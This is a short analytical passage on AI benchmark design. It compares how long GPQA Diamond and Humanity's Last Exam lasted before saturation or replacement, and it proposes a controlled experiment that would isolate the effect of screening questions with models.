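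Comparing GPQA Diamond with Humanity's Last Exam can't show how screening questions with models affected how long each benchmark lasted, because the two also differ in other ways. GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science from November 2023, and its builders judged difficulty by how well people did. It lasted 34 months, until Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index on 4 September 2026 because models had saturated it. Humanity's Last Exam, which was screened with models, stayed in use for 21 months after its launch, but the best scores were still far from the maximum when a refined version replaced it. The exam also appeared later, when models were improving from a higher level, and most of its questions need a written answer, whereas GPQA's are multiple-choice.

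A builder could isolate the effect of screening by drawing two tests of equal size from one pool of questions, one screened and one random, and giving both to every new model for several years. The two tests would have the same authors, subjects, format and dates. OpenTWBench comes close to this design, because its builders publish the difficulty of each question and have the 969 questions that all seven models answered correctly. If they gave those questions to the models that now score above 85%, they could see how much of the screened set's remaining difficulty comes from the screening.
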